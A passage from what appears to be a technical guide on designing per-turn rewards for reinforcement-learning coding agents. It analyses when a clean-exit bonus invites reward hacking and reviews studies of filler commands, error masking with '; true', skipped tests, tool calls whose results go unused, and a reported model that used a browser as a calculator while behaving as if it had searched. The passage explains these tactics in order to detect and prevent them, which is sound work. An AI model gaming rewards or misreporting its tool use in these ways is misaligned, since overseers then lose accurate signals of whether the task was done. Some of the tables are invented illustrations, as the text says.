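The designer can check whether clean exits go with success without training a model, because the groups used to measure the all-fail share already contain the exit status of every command and the verifier's verdict on every episode. The test should use the quantity that the bonus will reward, which here is the number of clean exits in an episode. Checking whether an episode contains any clean exit would be pointless, since nearly all do. The share of commands that exit cleanly would also be the wrong measure, because a failed episode may run to the 30-turn limit and collect more clean exits than a quick success.

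Here is an invented example with 200 episodes, divided at 15 clean exits.

| Invented data | Passed hidden tests | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more clean exits | 30 | 70 |
| Fewer than 15 | 10 | 90 |

Episodes with many clean exits passed 30% of the time and the others 10%. For a table with cells $a$ and $b$ in the first row and $c$ and $d$ in the second, the correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{30 \times 90 - 70 \times 10}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 40 \times 160}} = 0.25$$

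A value of 0 means no association, and 1 means a perfect one. With 200 independent episodes, chance alone would typically produce a value about 0.07 above or below 0, so 0.25 looks like modest but real support for the bonus.

The results look different if the designer separates the tasks by difficulty. This second invented table splits the same 200 episodes into easy tasks, where the agent succeeds 40% of the time, and hard tasks, where it never succeeds.

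| Invented data | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, 15 or more clean exits | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Easy tasks, fewer than 15 | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Hard tasks, 15 or more clean exits | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| Hard tasks, fewer than 15 | 0 | 75 | 0% |

Within each kind of task, the number of clean exits is not correlated with success. The overall correlation arose because commands fail more often on hard tasks, perhaps because more of the program is broken. GRPO compares episodes only with others on the same task, so this correlation doesn't help training. The designer should compare the number of clean exits in passing and failing episodes within each group, then average over the groups.

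The designer wanted the bonus for all-fail groups, but these groups contain no passes, so they can't show whether clean exits correlate with success. The designer therefore has to test this on groups with mixed results and assume that the same relation holds on harder tasks. To check that assumption, the designer can measure whether, in all-fail groups, episodes with more clean exits also pass more of the individual hidden tests. Someone can also read the highest- and lowest-ranked failures from a few dozen groups and judge which came closer to success.

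The correlation also depends on accurate verdicts, but a policy may have fooled the check that produces them, and sandbox faults can corrupt them. Before Kuaishou's team fixed its framework, wrong environment variables in the sandbox corrupted about 6% to 7% of verdicts. Random reversals at that rate would weaken the measured correlation between any signal and success by roughly an eighth, and reversals that affect some tasks more than others could raise or lower it.

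### Iterative Reward Calibration

Modecrua and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 5,952 episodes. They trained agents on the airline tasks in Tau-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In each task, a language model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. Each task also lists reference actions, which are the tool calls in a correct solution. During training, they sampled four episodes per task, each with up to 40 turns.

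They based their first per-turn rewards on intuition. A call that matched a reference action earned the most, and a read-only call, such as looking up a reservation, earned 0.3. Messages to the customer earned nothing, and a duplicate call earned −0.2. After training with these values, they compared how often each type of turn occurred in passing and failing episodes, and revised the rewards. The passing and failing columns below show the paper's percentages.

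| Type of turn | First reward | Passing | Failing | Gap | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference action | 1.0 | 68.4 | 1.3 | +67.1 | 1.0 |
| Partial match | 0.5 to 0.99 | 54.2 | 45.8 | +8.4 | unchanged |
| Read-only call | 0.3 | 50.1 | 50.0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Other call that changes the database | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| Error | −0.1 | 12.0 | 88.0 | −76.0 | −0.1 |

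Read-only calls were equally common in passing and failing episodes, while errors were concentrated in failing ones. An agent needs lookups to do the job, but it makes them whether or not it succeeds, so rewarding them doesn't separate good episodes from bad. This matters for a clean-exit bonus because many of the commands that exit cleanly in a repair task only read files. The finding about errors applies less well to shell commands, where a non-zero exit may mean a failed test or an unsuccessful search, and either can give the agent information it needs.

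The figures in this table don't all seem to be calculated the same way. The paper defines the gap as a difference in frequency between passing and failing episodes. But the figures for partial matches and errors each add up to 100, as if they showed what share of those turns occurred in passing and failing episodes. The figures for exact matches and other database changes don't. If the partial-match figures are shares of this kind, their gap of +8.4 is misleading. About 56% of the training episodes passed, so a type of turn unrelated to success would also have about 56% of its occurrences in passing episodes, close to the 54.2% for partial matches. The figures for other database changes also conflict with a note elsewhere in the paper that 98.5% of these changes occur in failing episodes. The contrast between errors and read-only calls is large enough to be credible despite these doubts,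 but the smaller gaps aren't a sound basis for setting a reward.

In the full procedure, Iterative Reward Calibration, the trainer collects episodes, sorts their turns into types, and computes how each type's presence in an episode correlates with success. A type with a correlation near zero gets no reward, and the others get a reward proportional to their correlation. The trainer then checks whether the advantages point in the intended direction and repeats the process if they don't, typically for two or three rounds in total. The published values don't follow the proportional rule closely. Errors and other database changes both receive a penalty of 0.1, although their gaps are −76.0 and −1.6, so the values evidently also depended on judgement.

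A call can mean the same thing as a reference action even if one has the number 123 and the other the text "123", or if their arguments are in a different order. Ignoring such differences removed 23.5% of the false positives in matching, according to the paper. Program repair has no equivalent list of correct commands, so the type of turn most closely tied to success in this study isn't available in the running example.

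The researchers evaluated the trained agents on 50 different airline tasks, four times each.

| Training | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO, outcome reward only | not reported | 54.0% |
| MT-GRPO, outcome reward only | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| MT-GRPO, intuitive per-turn rewards | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Intuitive rewards, revised advantage formula | not reported | 56.5% |
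| Calibrated rewards | 59.1% to 68.0% | 69.5% |

MT-GRPO is a version of GRPO that also compares each turn's reward with the rewards at the same position in the group's other episodes. With the intuitive rewards, both models ended up worse than before training. The 30B model scored 14 points lower than with outcome rewards alone, even though about 56% of episodes passed during training in both runs.

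Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of that 14-point gap, or about 10 points, to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the outcome-only run. That leaves about 4 points for the rewards themselves. They attribute 25% of the gap to updates spread over uninformative turns and 5% to advantages that pointed the wrong way. These shares are estimates, since the runs also differed in length (60 steps for the outcome-only run and 187 for the other). The length may matter, because the 4B model's outcome-only run declined significantly after step 70. Ordinary GRPO, with no per-turn reward, also left the 30B model below its untrained score, at 54.0%, so such a drop doesn't by itself show that a bonus is bad.

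The 25% share is based on the observation that in outcome-only training, 27.5% of turns gave no update and 86.4% of the remaining update fell on turns where correct and incorrect actions diverged. With the intuitive rewards, the second figure was 47.5%, and 26.5% of the update went to read-only calls and other database changes. According to the paper, outcome-only training gives every turn of an episode the same advantage, so it is hard to see how it could focus on particular turns in this way.

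MT-GRPO adds the advantage from the per-turn rewards to the advantage from the outcome. For read-only calls, the per-turn advantage averaged +0.05, but the sum averaged −0.65, so training made these calls less likely even though the designers had rewarded them positively. The revised formula discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per turn and gives the outcome advantage a weight of 0.3. On the recorded episodes, this removed the mismatches in sign between reward and advantage. In training, it raised the 30B model's score only from 54.0% to 56.5%, still below the untrained model.

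The gain from calibration is uncertain. On 200 simulations, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points even if the simulations are independent, and these are not, because each task was run four times. The calibrated 30B model beat the outcome-only one by 1.5 points, or three simulations. The share of tasks it solved on all four attempts rose more clearly, from 44% to 53%. For the 4B model, the paper's headline figure of 66.7% is the top of a range that began at 59.1%. A second calibrated version, with a higher learning rate, scored 62.0%, less than the untrained model. A third reached 68.0%, but it also had a new prompt, improved matching of calls and 430 steps of training. The study gives stronger evidence for checking a per-turn reward before using it than for the particular values it arrived at.

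### Why the correlation may not survive training

A correlation between errors and task failure in recorded episodes describes the policy that produced those episodes. Under that policy, both may result from something else, such as the agent misunderstanding the program. Training against the errors can then remove them without correcting the misunderstanding.

The first invented table shows how this could happen. Suppose the bonus teaches the agent to add directory listings until every episode has at least 15 clean exits, without affecting any repair. The 100 episodes that used to fall short move to the top row, along with their 10 passes, so that row now contains all 200 episodes and all 40 passes. The average bonus has risen, but the success rate is still 20%, and the correlation no longer exists because the bottom row is empty.

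The bonus could also raise the success rate. If the agent had been failing because misspelt commands used up its 30 turns, rewarding clean exits might leave it more turns for the repair. The designer can't distinguish the two cases from the recorded episodes, because errors and failures occur together in both. The designer can distinguish them with a short training run that includes the bonus, as long as the run is judged by the hidden tests rather than by the total reward.

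Modecrua and colleagues plan to automate the calibration by periodically recomputing the correlations from recent episodes during training and adjusting the rewards to match. This would detect a signal that no longer correlates with success, but only after the policy has trained on it. The rule would also need to handle a signal that has come to be always present, since its correlation is then undefined. And if the rule withdraws a reward once its correlation fades, the old behaviour may return and restore the correlation, so the reward could switch on and off for the rest of the run.

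## Predicting how the policy will collect the bonus without doing the task

A designer can predict much of the gaming before training by comparing the reward for a useful command with the reward for a useless one.

### The condition at one turn

Suppose the agent in the running example can run either of two commands. The useful one exits cleanly with probability $q$ and raises the chance of an eventual repair by $d$. The other is *filler*, a command that always exits cleanly and does nothing for the repair. Each clean exit earns a bonus $b$, a repair earns 1, and $p_0$ is the chance of a repair if the agent runs the filler. The expected rewards are

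$$\text{useful: } p_0 + d + bq \qquad\qquad \text{filler: } p_0 + b$$

so training favours the filler when

$$b(1 - q) > d$$

The left side is the bonus the agent can expect to lose by risking an error, and the right side is the outcome reward it can expect to gain. With $b = 0.05$ and $q = 0.6$, the left side is 0.02, so the useful command has to raise the chance of a repair by more than 2 percentage points to earn more than filler. With the bonus of 0.01 from the earlier examples, the threshold is 0.4 percentage points.

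The threshold depends heavily on the command. The chances of a clean exit in this table are invented, and the bonus is 0.05.

| Useful command | Chance of a clean exit | Gain needed to beat filler |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file the agent has already located | 98% | 0.1 points |
| Edit a line | 90% | 0.5 points |
| Run an unfamiliar program | 60% | 2 points |
| Reproduce the crash | 0% | 5 points |

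The bonus again weighs most heavily on reproducing the crash.

Early in training, few commands can clear the two-point threshold. Suppose the agent repairs the program in 2% of its attempts and already runs a certain diagnostic command in every one. If no repair is possible without that command, dropping it lowers the success rate from 2% to 0, so $d$ is 0.02. An indispensable command therefore only ties with filler, and most commands have a smaller $d$. On a task the agent never solves, $d$ is 0, and any bonus favours filler over a command that might fail. Such tasks produce the all-fail groups for which the designer wanted the bonus.

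$d$ is so low because it depends on the rest of the policy. An error trace helps only an agent that can interpret it and then write the correct edit. As the agent gets better at this, $d$ rises, and the useful command may eventually earn more than filler. But by then the agent may rarely try anything but filler, and training can reinforce only the commands that appear in sampled episodes.

The bonus is also much easier to learn from than the outcome. Suppose the success rate is 2% with the useful command and 0% with filler. A trainer would need about 200 episodes of each kind before the difference in success rate reached two standard errors. The difference in bonuses is also worth 0.02 on average, but it would reach two standard errors after about 6 episodes of each kind if the trainer credited each bonus to its own turn. So even when the two sides of the condition are equal, early updates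 will probably favor filler.

### What the one-turn model leaves out

The model assumes that each filler command takes the place of a useful one. But an agent that repairs the program in 7 turns has 23 left, and filler in those turns doesn't replace any useful work. The agent can either finish or collect $b$ for another command, so any positive bonus favours filler, however good the agent is. The condition therefore understates the problem for short tasks and capable agents.

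In other cases the model overstates the problem. A command that exits with an error can prevent later errors, for example by showing that a library is missing before the agent writes three scripts that import it. Those later clean exits should count toward the useful command's total, but the model omits them. Filler also uses up context and, when turns are scarce, can leave the agent too few to finish the repair. Training will discourage filler once the agent succeeds often enough for that loss to appear in the returns.

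The model also assumes that the agent will try filler, because training can't reinforce a command that the policy never produces. In practice, this limit offers little protection, since language models learn from enormous numbers of shell scripts full of `echo`, `ls` and commands with `true` as their fallback. Training only has to make these existing patterns more frequent.

Finally, the condition ignores GRPO's rescaling within each group. The update usually follows the condition in direction, but its strength may depend little on the size of $b$.

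### Six behaviours to expect

In the repair task, the condition suggests looking for these behaviours.

- Commands that cannot fail. `echo "checking totals"` exits with 0 whatever the state of the program. So does a line that contains only a comment, such as `# inspect the parser`.
- Masked errors. `python sales.py; true` still prints the error trace but exits with 0.
- One command split into many. `cat sales.py utils.py config.py` earns one bonus. Printing each file in a separate turn earns three.
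- Repeated reads. The agent runs `cat sales.py` in turns 9, 12 and 15, although the file hasn't changed.
- Avoided tests. After an edit, the agent runs `python -m py_compile sales.py`, which checks the syntax of the script without running it. This exits with 0 even if the script would crash on every input file.
- Needless tool calls. With the repair complete, the agent runs `pwd`, `date` and `ls` until it reaches the turn limit.

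Of these, masking errors is probably the easiest for the policy to learn, because the agent still sees the trace, so $d$ stays about the same while $q$ rises to 1. Masking hurts the designer more than the agent, since the exit statuses in the logs no longer show which commands failed. Splitting uses up turns, so it helps the agent only when it has turns to spare or when the harness allows several calls in one turn. Avoided tests are the hardest to notice in a log, because every command looks sensible and the only sign of trouble is that the agent has stopped running the script.

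Reinforcement learning produced behaviour of this kind long before language models. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal, with a reward for progress towards it and no penalty for riding away. The cyclist learned to circle near the start, earning a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. At about the same time, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a simulated soccer robot for touching the ball. It learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Repeating `cat sales.py` under a clean-exit bonus would be the same kind of behaviour, because the agent can keep earning the reward without getting closer to the goal.

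### Filler in a trained coding agent

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) measured how much filler a coding agent produces with and without a penalty for it. The agent first writes a plan with stages such as reproducing the issue and verifying the fix. A language model translates the plan into formal conditions in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and assigns each turn to a stage. A stage scores +1 if its conditions hold when the agent leaves it and −1 if they don't. Code checks some conditions, and a second language model judges the rest.

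The stage score and the outcome are both +1 or −1, but the stage score counts for much less. Its weight is 0.2 in failed episodes and 0.5 in successful ones, and the trainer uses it only in groups where no episode succeeds or at least 75% do. Even so, the researchers expected the agent to game the judge. For instance, if a stage requires repeatedly fixing and retesting the program, an agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything, and the judge may accept this. The researchers therefore added an automatic penalty for turns that contain filler.

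To measure the effect, they trained Qwen-3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on software repairs for 30 steps, with and without the penalty. They then evaluated both versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real code repositories.

| Version | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0% |
| Stage rewards without the filler penalty | 49.4% |
| Stage rewards with the filler penalty | 56.0% |

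The agent trained without the penalty made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with it, and repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model. Wang and colleagues describe `echo` commands, placeholders and repeated reads that filled the context and contributed little to the repair. They saw almost none of this in the agent trained with the penalty.

The agent that produced filler still improved on its starting score, by a little under half as much as the other agent. In a similar set-up, an agent trained only on outcomes improved for 15 steps but had fallen back to roughly its starting score by step 20, so a gamed stage reward may have been better than none. On 500 issues, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 6.6-point gap is probably real for these two trained models. A second pair of training runs might well produce a different gap.

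The agent here gamed a stage reward that depended partly on a model's judgement and included no bonus for exit codes. Filler earned that reward only if the judge misclassified it as work, whereas a clean-exit bonus, even when applied correctly, rewards any filler that exits cleanly. This suggests that the incentive to produce filler would be at least as strong under a clean-exit bonus, but that is an inference from a different reward.

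The penalty covers six patterns:

- a third consecutive run of the same command
- commands that do nothing, such as `true`, `exit 0` or `sleep`
- shell commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- turns before the last one that contain no tool call
- repeated commands within a stage when the agent has changed nothing in between

Much of this overlaps with the predictions from the one-turn condition, but the list has no rule against masking errors or avoiding tests. Neither would have helped the agent much in this study, which didn't reward exit codes. But a designer who copied the list to protect a clean-exit bonus would not prevent either one.

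### Successful calls that do nothing

*CodeDance*, in which a model writes code to examine images, provides a closer match to a gamed clean-exit bonus. The team trained one version with the reward from an earlier system, DeepEyes. This reward adds credit for every successful tool call in an episode that ends with the right answer. In one logged episode, the model answers correctly and then writes a code block containing only a comment that the task needs no code because the answer is visible in the image. The log records a tool success rate of 100%.

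This version also made more calls overall. Compared with training on correct answers and format alone, average turns per question rose from 1.42 to 2.26, while average accuracy across seven benchmarks fell from 66.8% to 65.6%. The share of code that ran successfully was 97% in both cases, so a designer who watched only that figure would have missed both changes.

The results behind these averages varied by benchmark. On CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a picture, turns nearly doubled from 1.22 to 2.35 and accuracy dropped from 89.0% to 83.1%. On V* Bench, which requires finding small details in large images, turns also doubled but accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.4%. Looking more closely at part of an image can help with small details, but those calls earned the same reward as unnecessary ones.

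The DeepEyes reward already had an obvious safeguard, since a call earned nothing unless the final answer was right. The safeguard failed because a model that already has the answer can add another call at almost no risk to the outcome reward, which is also why spare turns are a problem in the repair task. The team's own reward instead shrinks as more of the group succeeds and turns slightly negative once about 85% of the episodes are correct. When they removed the negative part, tool use rose steadily during training but accuracy improved only marginally.

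*Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi, 2025) reports surplus calls in a simpler setting. The researchers trained three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to answer a request with the right function calls, written in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Their early rewards deducted only a little for small errors, so a redundant call still earned something, and the models added extra calls to hedge their answers. In the final reward, the credit for function names and arguments shrinks in proportion to the surplus, so an answer with twice as many calls as necessary earns half that credit. The researchers saw the extra calls during development but give no count of them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

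In the same study, all three models produced valid JSON every time after training, but their overall accuracy was 22.0%, 26.6% and 71.1%. The most accurate model had already produced valid JSON in every answer before training, when its accuracy was 6.1%. It would have earned a bonus for parsed calls in full from the first step. Paprunia and colleagues noticed that the models learned the format quickly, so they cut the format reward from 0.5 to 0.125 to leave more of the reward for choosing the right function and arguments.

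### Penalties for code that fails

The one-turn condition is much the same for a penalty. If a failed command is penalised by $c$ and a clean one gets no reward, a useful command has an expected value of $d - c(1-q)$ relative to filler, so training favours filler when $c(1-q) > d$. Under a penalty, however, the agent can do as well by running no command as by running filler.

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, tested a penalty for failed code on models that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. A correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one −1. They had noticed that correct responses tended to contain code that ran without errors, so they tried deducting 0.5 from the reward for any response whose code failed. This didn't improve accuracy in their test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

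Their explanation is that the penalty may encourage overly simple code, which fails less often but also solves fewer problems. The paper doesn't test this guess, but the reward values in this condition make it plausible. A correct answer is worth 2 more than an incorrect one, so a penalty of 0.5 is a quarter of that difference. If 60% of a model's ambitious programs ran without errors, they would have to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points to earn a higher average reward than trivial programs that always ran.

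The penalty may also have added little because the code was already improving without it. In the default runs, where the reward depended only on the answer, the share of responses that contained code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps, and the share of code that ran without errors rose steadily. Li and colleagues had found that clean execution correlated with success, but rewarding it directly brought no gain.

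The penalty in *CodeDance* is the same size and had a more favourable result. With the penalty, 99% of the code ran, compared with 91% without it, which was expected because the penalty directly targets code that fails to run. Average accuracy was only 0.6 points higher with the penalty (68.1% compared with 67.5%), and the effect was uneven, with five benchmarks higher and two lower. Accuracy was 3.8 points higher on CountBench but 1.6 points lower on V* Bench.

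Several differences between the two studies could explain the results. *ToRL* lowers the reward of the whole response, while *CodeDance* penalizes individual turns. *CodeDance* also rewards successful calls on hard questions, so a model that stops writing code avoids the penalty but also loses that reward. Its model is larger, with 7 billion parameters, and works on images. Neither result transfers directly to a shell agent, whose failed commands are often useful.

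### Calls whose results go unused

An agent can also run a sensible command, get a clean exit and then ignore the output. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this in research agents, which answer questions by searching the web, document collections and knowledge graphs. Trainers usually reward these agents for well-formed calls and correct answers. A policy can earn both rewards even though its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return, which the paper calls *tool-call hacking*.

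The paper describes two symptoms. In one, the agent falls into a fixed pattern of calls or relies on a single tool whatever the question. In the other, the agent makes calls that don't affect its reasoning. The first is visible in logs, but detecting the second requires changing the returned content in a way that should matter and checking whether the agent's reasoning or answer changes.

Ma and colleagues leave code and mathematics tools out of their analysis, reasoning that failures there usually show up as errors or wrong values. That is reasonable when the reward depends on the result of the code, but less convincing for a clean-exit bonus, because `cat sales.py` exits with 0 whether or not the agent uses the file. Their study provides no evidence about shell agents, but their experiment would work on them. A designer could replay an episode up to the point where the agent reads a file,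 substitute a version with a different bug, and check whether the next edit changes.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports a related behaviour that OpenAI found in a released product. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. In the system card for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists this among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Anyone measuring research by the number of successful browser calls would have included these calculations.

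The behaviour was rare but persisted in later models. In the ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed, it occurred in about 11 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35 from GPT-5.4. These counts don't identify what in training encouraged it. Such behaviour can also be hard to forecast. The researchers had used GPT-5.4 to regenerate responses in earlier conversations and predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. A designer who looks for gaming in a simplified container could underestimate it for the same reason.

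None of these experiments gave a shell agent a bonus for each clean exit, and *SpeechGym*, which did reward successful tool calls, reported no farming of that reward. The predictions for the repair task are therefore based on the one-turn condition and on similar behaviour under related rewards. That is enough to justify a quick test before training.

### Scoring agents that do nothing

The designer can test the proposed reward by writing a few scripted agents that don't attempt the repair, running them in the real container and computing their returns. This takes a few minutes and requires no language model. For comparison, the designer also scores some recorded episodes, both successful and failed.

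This table applies the test to the running example at two bonus sizes. The successful episode is the seven-command one described at the start. The failed episode is the earlier 20-command one in which the agent tested its edit.

| Agent | Clean exits | Repaired | Return, bonus 0.05 | Return, bonus 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at once | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Runs `true` for 30 turns | 30 | No | 1.50 | 0.30 |
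| Failed episode | 14 | No | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Successful episode | 5 | Yes | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Successful episode with `; true` after every command | 7 | Yes | 1.35 | 1.07 |
| Successful episode, then `true` until turn 30 | 28 | Yes | 2.40 | 1.28 |

With a bonus of 0.05, an agent that runs `true` 30 times earns more than one that repairs the program in eight turns. A bonus of 0.01 corrects that, but the do-nothing agent still earns about twice as much as one that honestly attempts the repair and fails. When every attempt in a group fails, that ranking determines the update, so the reward should rank every do-nothing script below both successes and honest failed attempts.

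The last two rows test for gaming by an agent that can do the task. Each starts from a real repair and adds something worthless, which raises the return at either bonus size. Rewriting recorded episodes this way shows whether a small change in the agent's actions would earn more reward without improving the result. The designer can test the other predicted behaviours the same way, by splitting a command that reads three files, repeating a read, or replacing a test run with a syntax check.

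The scripts should vary their filler. A rule against repeated commands will catch an agent that runs `true` 30 times, but perhaps not one that runs `pwd`, then `ls`, then `ls -a`, or one that reads every file in the container once. If the reward has a rule against filler, at least one script should be designed to get around it. Each script should also go through the verifier. If one passes the hidden tests, the outcome reward is faulty too, and changing the bonus won't fix it.

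A good result rules out only the tricks that the designer thought of. To find others, the designer can give a capable language model the reward code and ask it for the highest-scoring sequence of commands that leaves the program unrepaired. Finding the easiest tricks before training begins is worth an afternoon.

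## Setting the size of the bonus against the outcome reward

With a bonus of 0.05 per turn, an agent can collect 1.50 over 30 turns, which is more than the outcome reward of 1. This is why the scripted agent that only ran `true` outscored a successful repair. The designer should therefore choose the maximum total bonus for an episode first, then derive the amount per turn from it.

The maximum total bonus is the size of each bonus multiplied by the number of times an agent can earn it. This maximum can grow even if nobody edits the reward. At 0.01 per clean exit and one call per turn, it is 0.30 over 30 turns, but it rises to 1.00 if someone raises the turn limit to 100. It rises further if the harness begins to accept several calls per turn.

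Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, use the term *reward flooding* for shaping rewards that pile up without the agent completing its task. They had a language model write reward functions for small grid-world puzzles, such as finding a key and unlocking a door, and then trained simple agents on them with PPO. The two most common faults in the model's first drafts were flooding and misreading the environment's data. On an easy puzzle, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time with no shaping and 85.3% with the first-draft rewards. On a puzzle that involved crossing lava, the rates were 64.4% and 38.2%. Because both faults were common, these figures don't isolate the effect of an oversized bonus.

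### Smaller bonus, cap or share

Suppose the bonuses in one episode may total at most 0.1. The simplest way to stay within this limit is to divide it by the maximum number of turns, which gives 0.0033 per clean exit. The designer could instead give a larger bonus, say 0.01, for each clean exit until the total reaches the 0.1 cap, or multiply 0.1 by the share of commands that exit cleanly. *MUA-RL* lists the share of successful tool calls among the rewards that earlier projects used.

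This table gives the returns for several agents under the original bonus and the three fixes to it. The successful repair takes eight commands, two of which exit with an error. The honest failed attempt is the earlier one with 20 commands.

| Agent | Clean exits | 0.05 each | 0.0033 each | 0.01 each, capped at 0.1 | 0.1 × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful repair | 6 of 8 | 1.30 | 1.020 | 1.060 | 1.075 |
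| Same repair, then 22 trivial commands | 28 of 30 | 2.40 | 1.093 | 1.100 | 1.093 |
| Honest failed attempt | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| Runs `true` once and finishes | 1 of 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Runs `true` 30 times | 30 of 30 | 1.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

All three repairs rank both successes above all three failures, but they still reward padding. With the smaller bonus, each of the 22 trivial commands adds 0.0033. With the cap, four trivial commands bring the total to 0.1, and any more add nothing.

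It may seem that the share can't be padded, because a trivial command increases both the number of clean exits and the number of commands. But 6 clean exits out of 8 is 75%, and 28 out of 30 is 93%. If $c$ of $n$ commands have exited cleanly, one more clean command raises the share by

$$\frac{c+1}{n+1} - \frac{c}{n} = \frac{n-c}{n(n+1)}$$

Each added trivial command raises the share whenever the episode contains an error, but by less as the episode gets longer. The first raises it from 75% to 77.8%, while the last adds only about 0.2 percentage points. An agent with no errors gains nothing by padding, so the share mainly rewards agents for adding trivial commands to offset their errors.

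The share also penalizes errors more heavily in short episodes. If the agent in the eight-command repair replaces one of its two failed commands with a clean one, its share rises to 87.5%, which adds 0.0125 to its bonus. Under the smaller bonus, the same replacement adds 0.0033. Reproducing the crash loses the agent almost four times as much reward under the share, although the two designs have the same budget. The designer also has to decide what bonus to give an agent that runs no commands, since 0 out of 0 is undefined. It should be 0, so that an agent can't collect the full bonus by finishing at once.

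A low cap limits gaming but removes much of the ranking that the designer wanted in groups where every episode fails. In the earlier example, four failed episodes had 24, 18, 12 and 6 clean exits. With 0.01 per exit and a cap of 0.1, the first three tie at 0.10 and the fourth gets 0.06.

None of these repairs ranks the honest failed attempt above the episode that runs `true` 30 times. The cap makes them tie, and the other two rank the `true` episode higher. Reducing the budget further won't help, because multiplying every bonus by the same factor leaves the failed episodes in the same order. Budgeting keeps filler from outscoring successes, but ranking failures sensibly requires a better signal or a different form of reward.

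### How much success a bounded bonus can cost

A bound on the total bonus does provide a guarantee about the best policy. For a policy $\pi$, let $p(\pi)$ be its probability of success and $S(\pi)$ its expected total bonus, which lies between 0 and $B$. The outcome reward is 1 or 0, so the expected return is $p(\pi) + S(\pi)$. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest probability of success and $\hat{\pi}$ the one with the highest expected return. By definition,

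$$p(\hat{\pi}) + S(\hat{\pi}) \ge p(\pi^*) + S(\pi^*)$$

Rearranging gives

$$p(\pi^*) - p(\hat{\pi}) \le S(\hat{\pi}) - S(\pi^*) \le B$$

The last step holds because $S(\hat{\pi})$ is at most $B$ and $S(\pi^*)$ is at least 0. A policy that maximizes the total return therefore gives up at most $B$ in success probability, or 10 percentage points when $B$ = 0.1. The proof does not depend on how the agent earns the bonus, so it covers a small bonus, a cap and a share.

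The bonus can lower the success rate. With $B$ = 0.1, a method that succeeds 41% of the time and always earns the full bonus has an expected return of 0.51, while one that succeeds 50% of the time and earns no bonus has an expected return of 0.50. Training that maximizes the return will favor the first method, which succeeds 9 percentage points less often.

In practice, a good method will usually earn some of the bonus, so the middle term of the inequality gives a tighter limit. Suppose the best way to repair programs has a clean share of 75%, which earns 0.075 of a possible 0.1. Another method can earn at most 0.025 more, so the loss is at most 2.5 points. The designer can roughly estimate this limit from the average bonus in recorded successes, although the best policy may work differently from the current one.

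The limit applies to the average over the training tasks. An average loss of 10 points could mean that the agent does slightly worse on every task, or that it stops solving a tenth of them entirely. A clean-exit bonus could plausibly cause the second pattern if some bugs can be found only by running the program until it crashes. Success rates for each type of task would show this even if the overall rate looked acceptable.

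Designers sometimes aim only for the much weaker condition that every success outscores every failure. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, any $B$ below 1 satisfies it. But at $B$ = 0.9, a method that succeeds 10% of the time with the full bonus averages 1.00, while one that succeeds 95% of the time with no bonus averages 0.95. The first method collects the bonus in every episode, including its failures, so its average return is higher even though each failure scores below any success.

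The designer can instead start from the largest acceptable loss. If that is 2 points, $B$ is 0.02, and a flat bonus over 30 turns comes to 0.0007 per clean exit. For other reward scales, the limit is the range of the total bonus divided by the difference between the rewards for success and failure:

$$\text{largest loss} = \frac{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}{R_{\text{success}} - R_{\text{failure}}}$$

Penalties also count in this calculation. If the agent earns 0.01 for a clean exit and loses 0.01 for an error, the total over 30 turns ranges from −0.30 to 0.30, so the limit is 60 points, twice what it would be with the bonus alone.

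### SPEAR's cap and schedule

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (September 2025) both caps and schedules its tool-call reward. Its training method, SPEAR, gives 1 for success and −1 for failure. It adds min(1, 0.1$n$) for $n$ turns with valid tool calls, and 0.1 if the agent formats every action correctly.

The highest-scoring failure gets −1 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.1, and the lowest-scoring success gets 1, so every success outscores every failure by at least 0.9. But the bonuses range from 0 to 1.1 and the outcome rewards differ by 2, so an agent that goes from no bonus to every bonus can lose up to 1.1 / 2, or 55 percentage points, of its success rate without lowering its expected return. For example, an agent that solves 30% of its tasks and collects every bonus has an expected return of −0.4 + 1.1 = 0.7, while an agent that solves 80% with no bonus has an expected return of 0.6.

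That comparison is somewhat unfair, since a competent agent would normally earn the format reward. If both agents earn it, the largest possible loss is 50 points. The turn limit can reduce that loss further. In SPEAR's mathematics runs with the shorter context, the agent had at most 8 turns, so its tool-call reward couldn't exceed 0.8 and the cap never took effect.

SPEAR also reduces the weight of the tool-call reward during training. At training step $t$, the weight is

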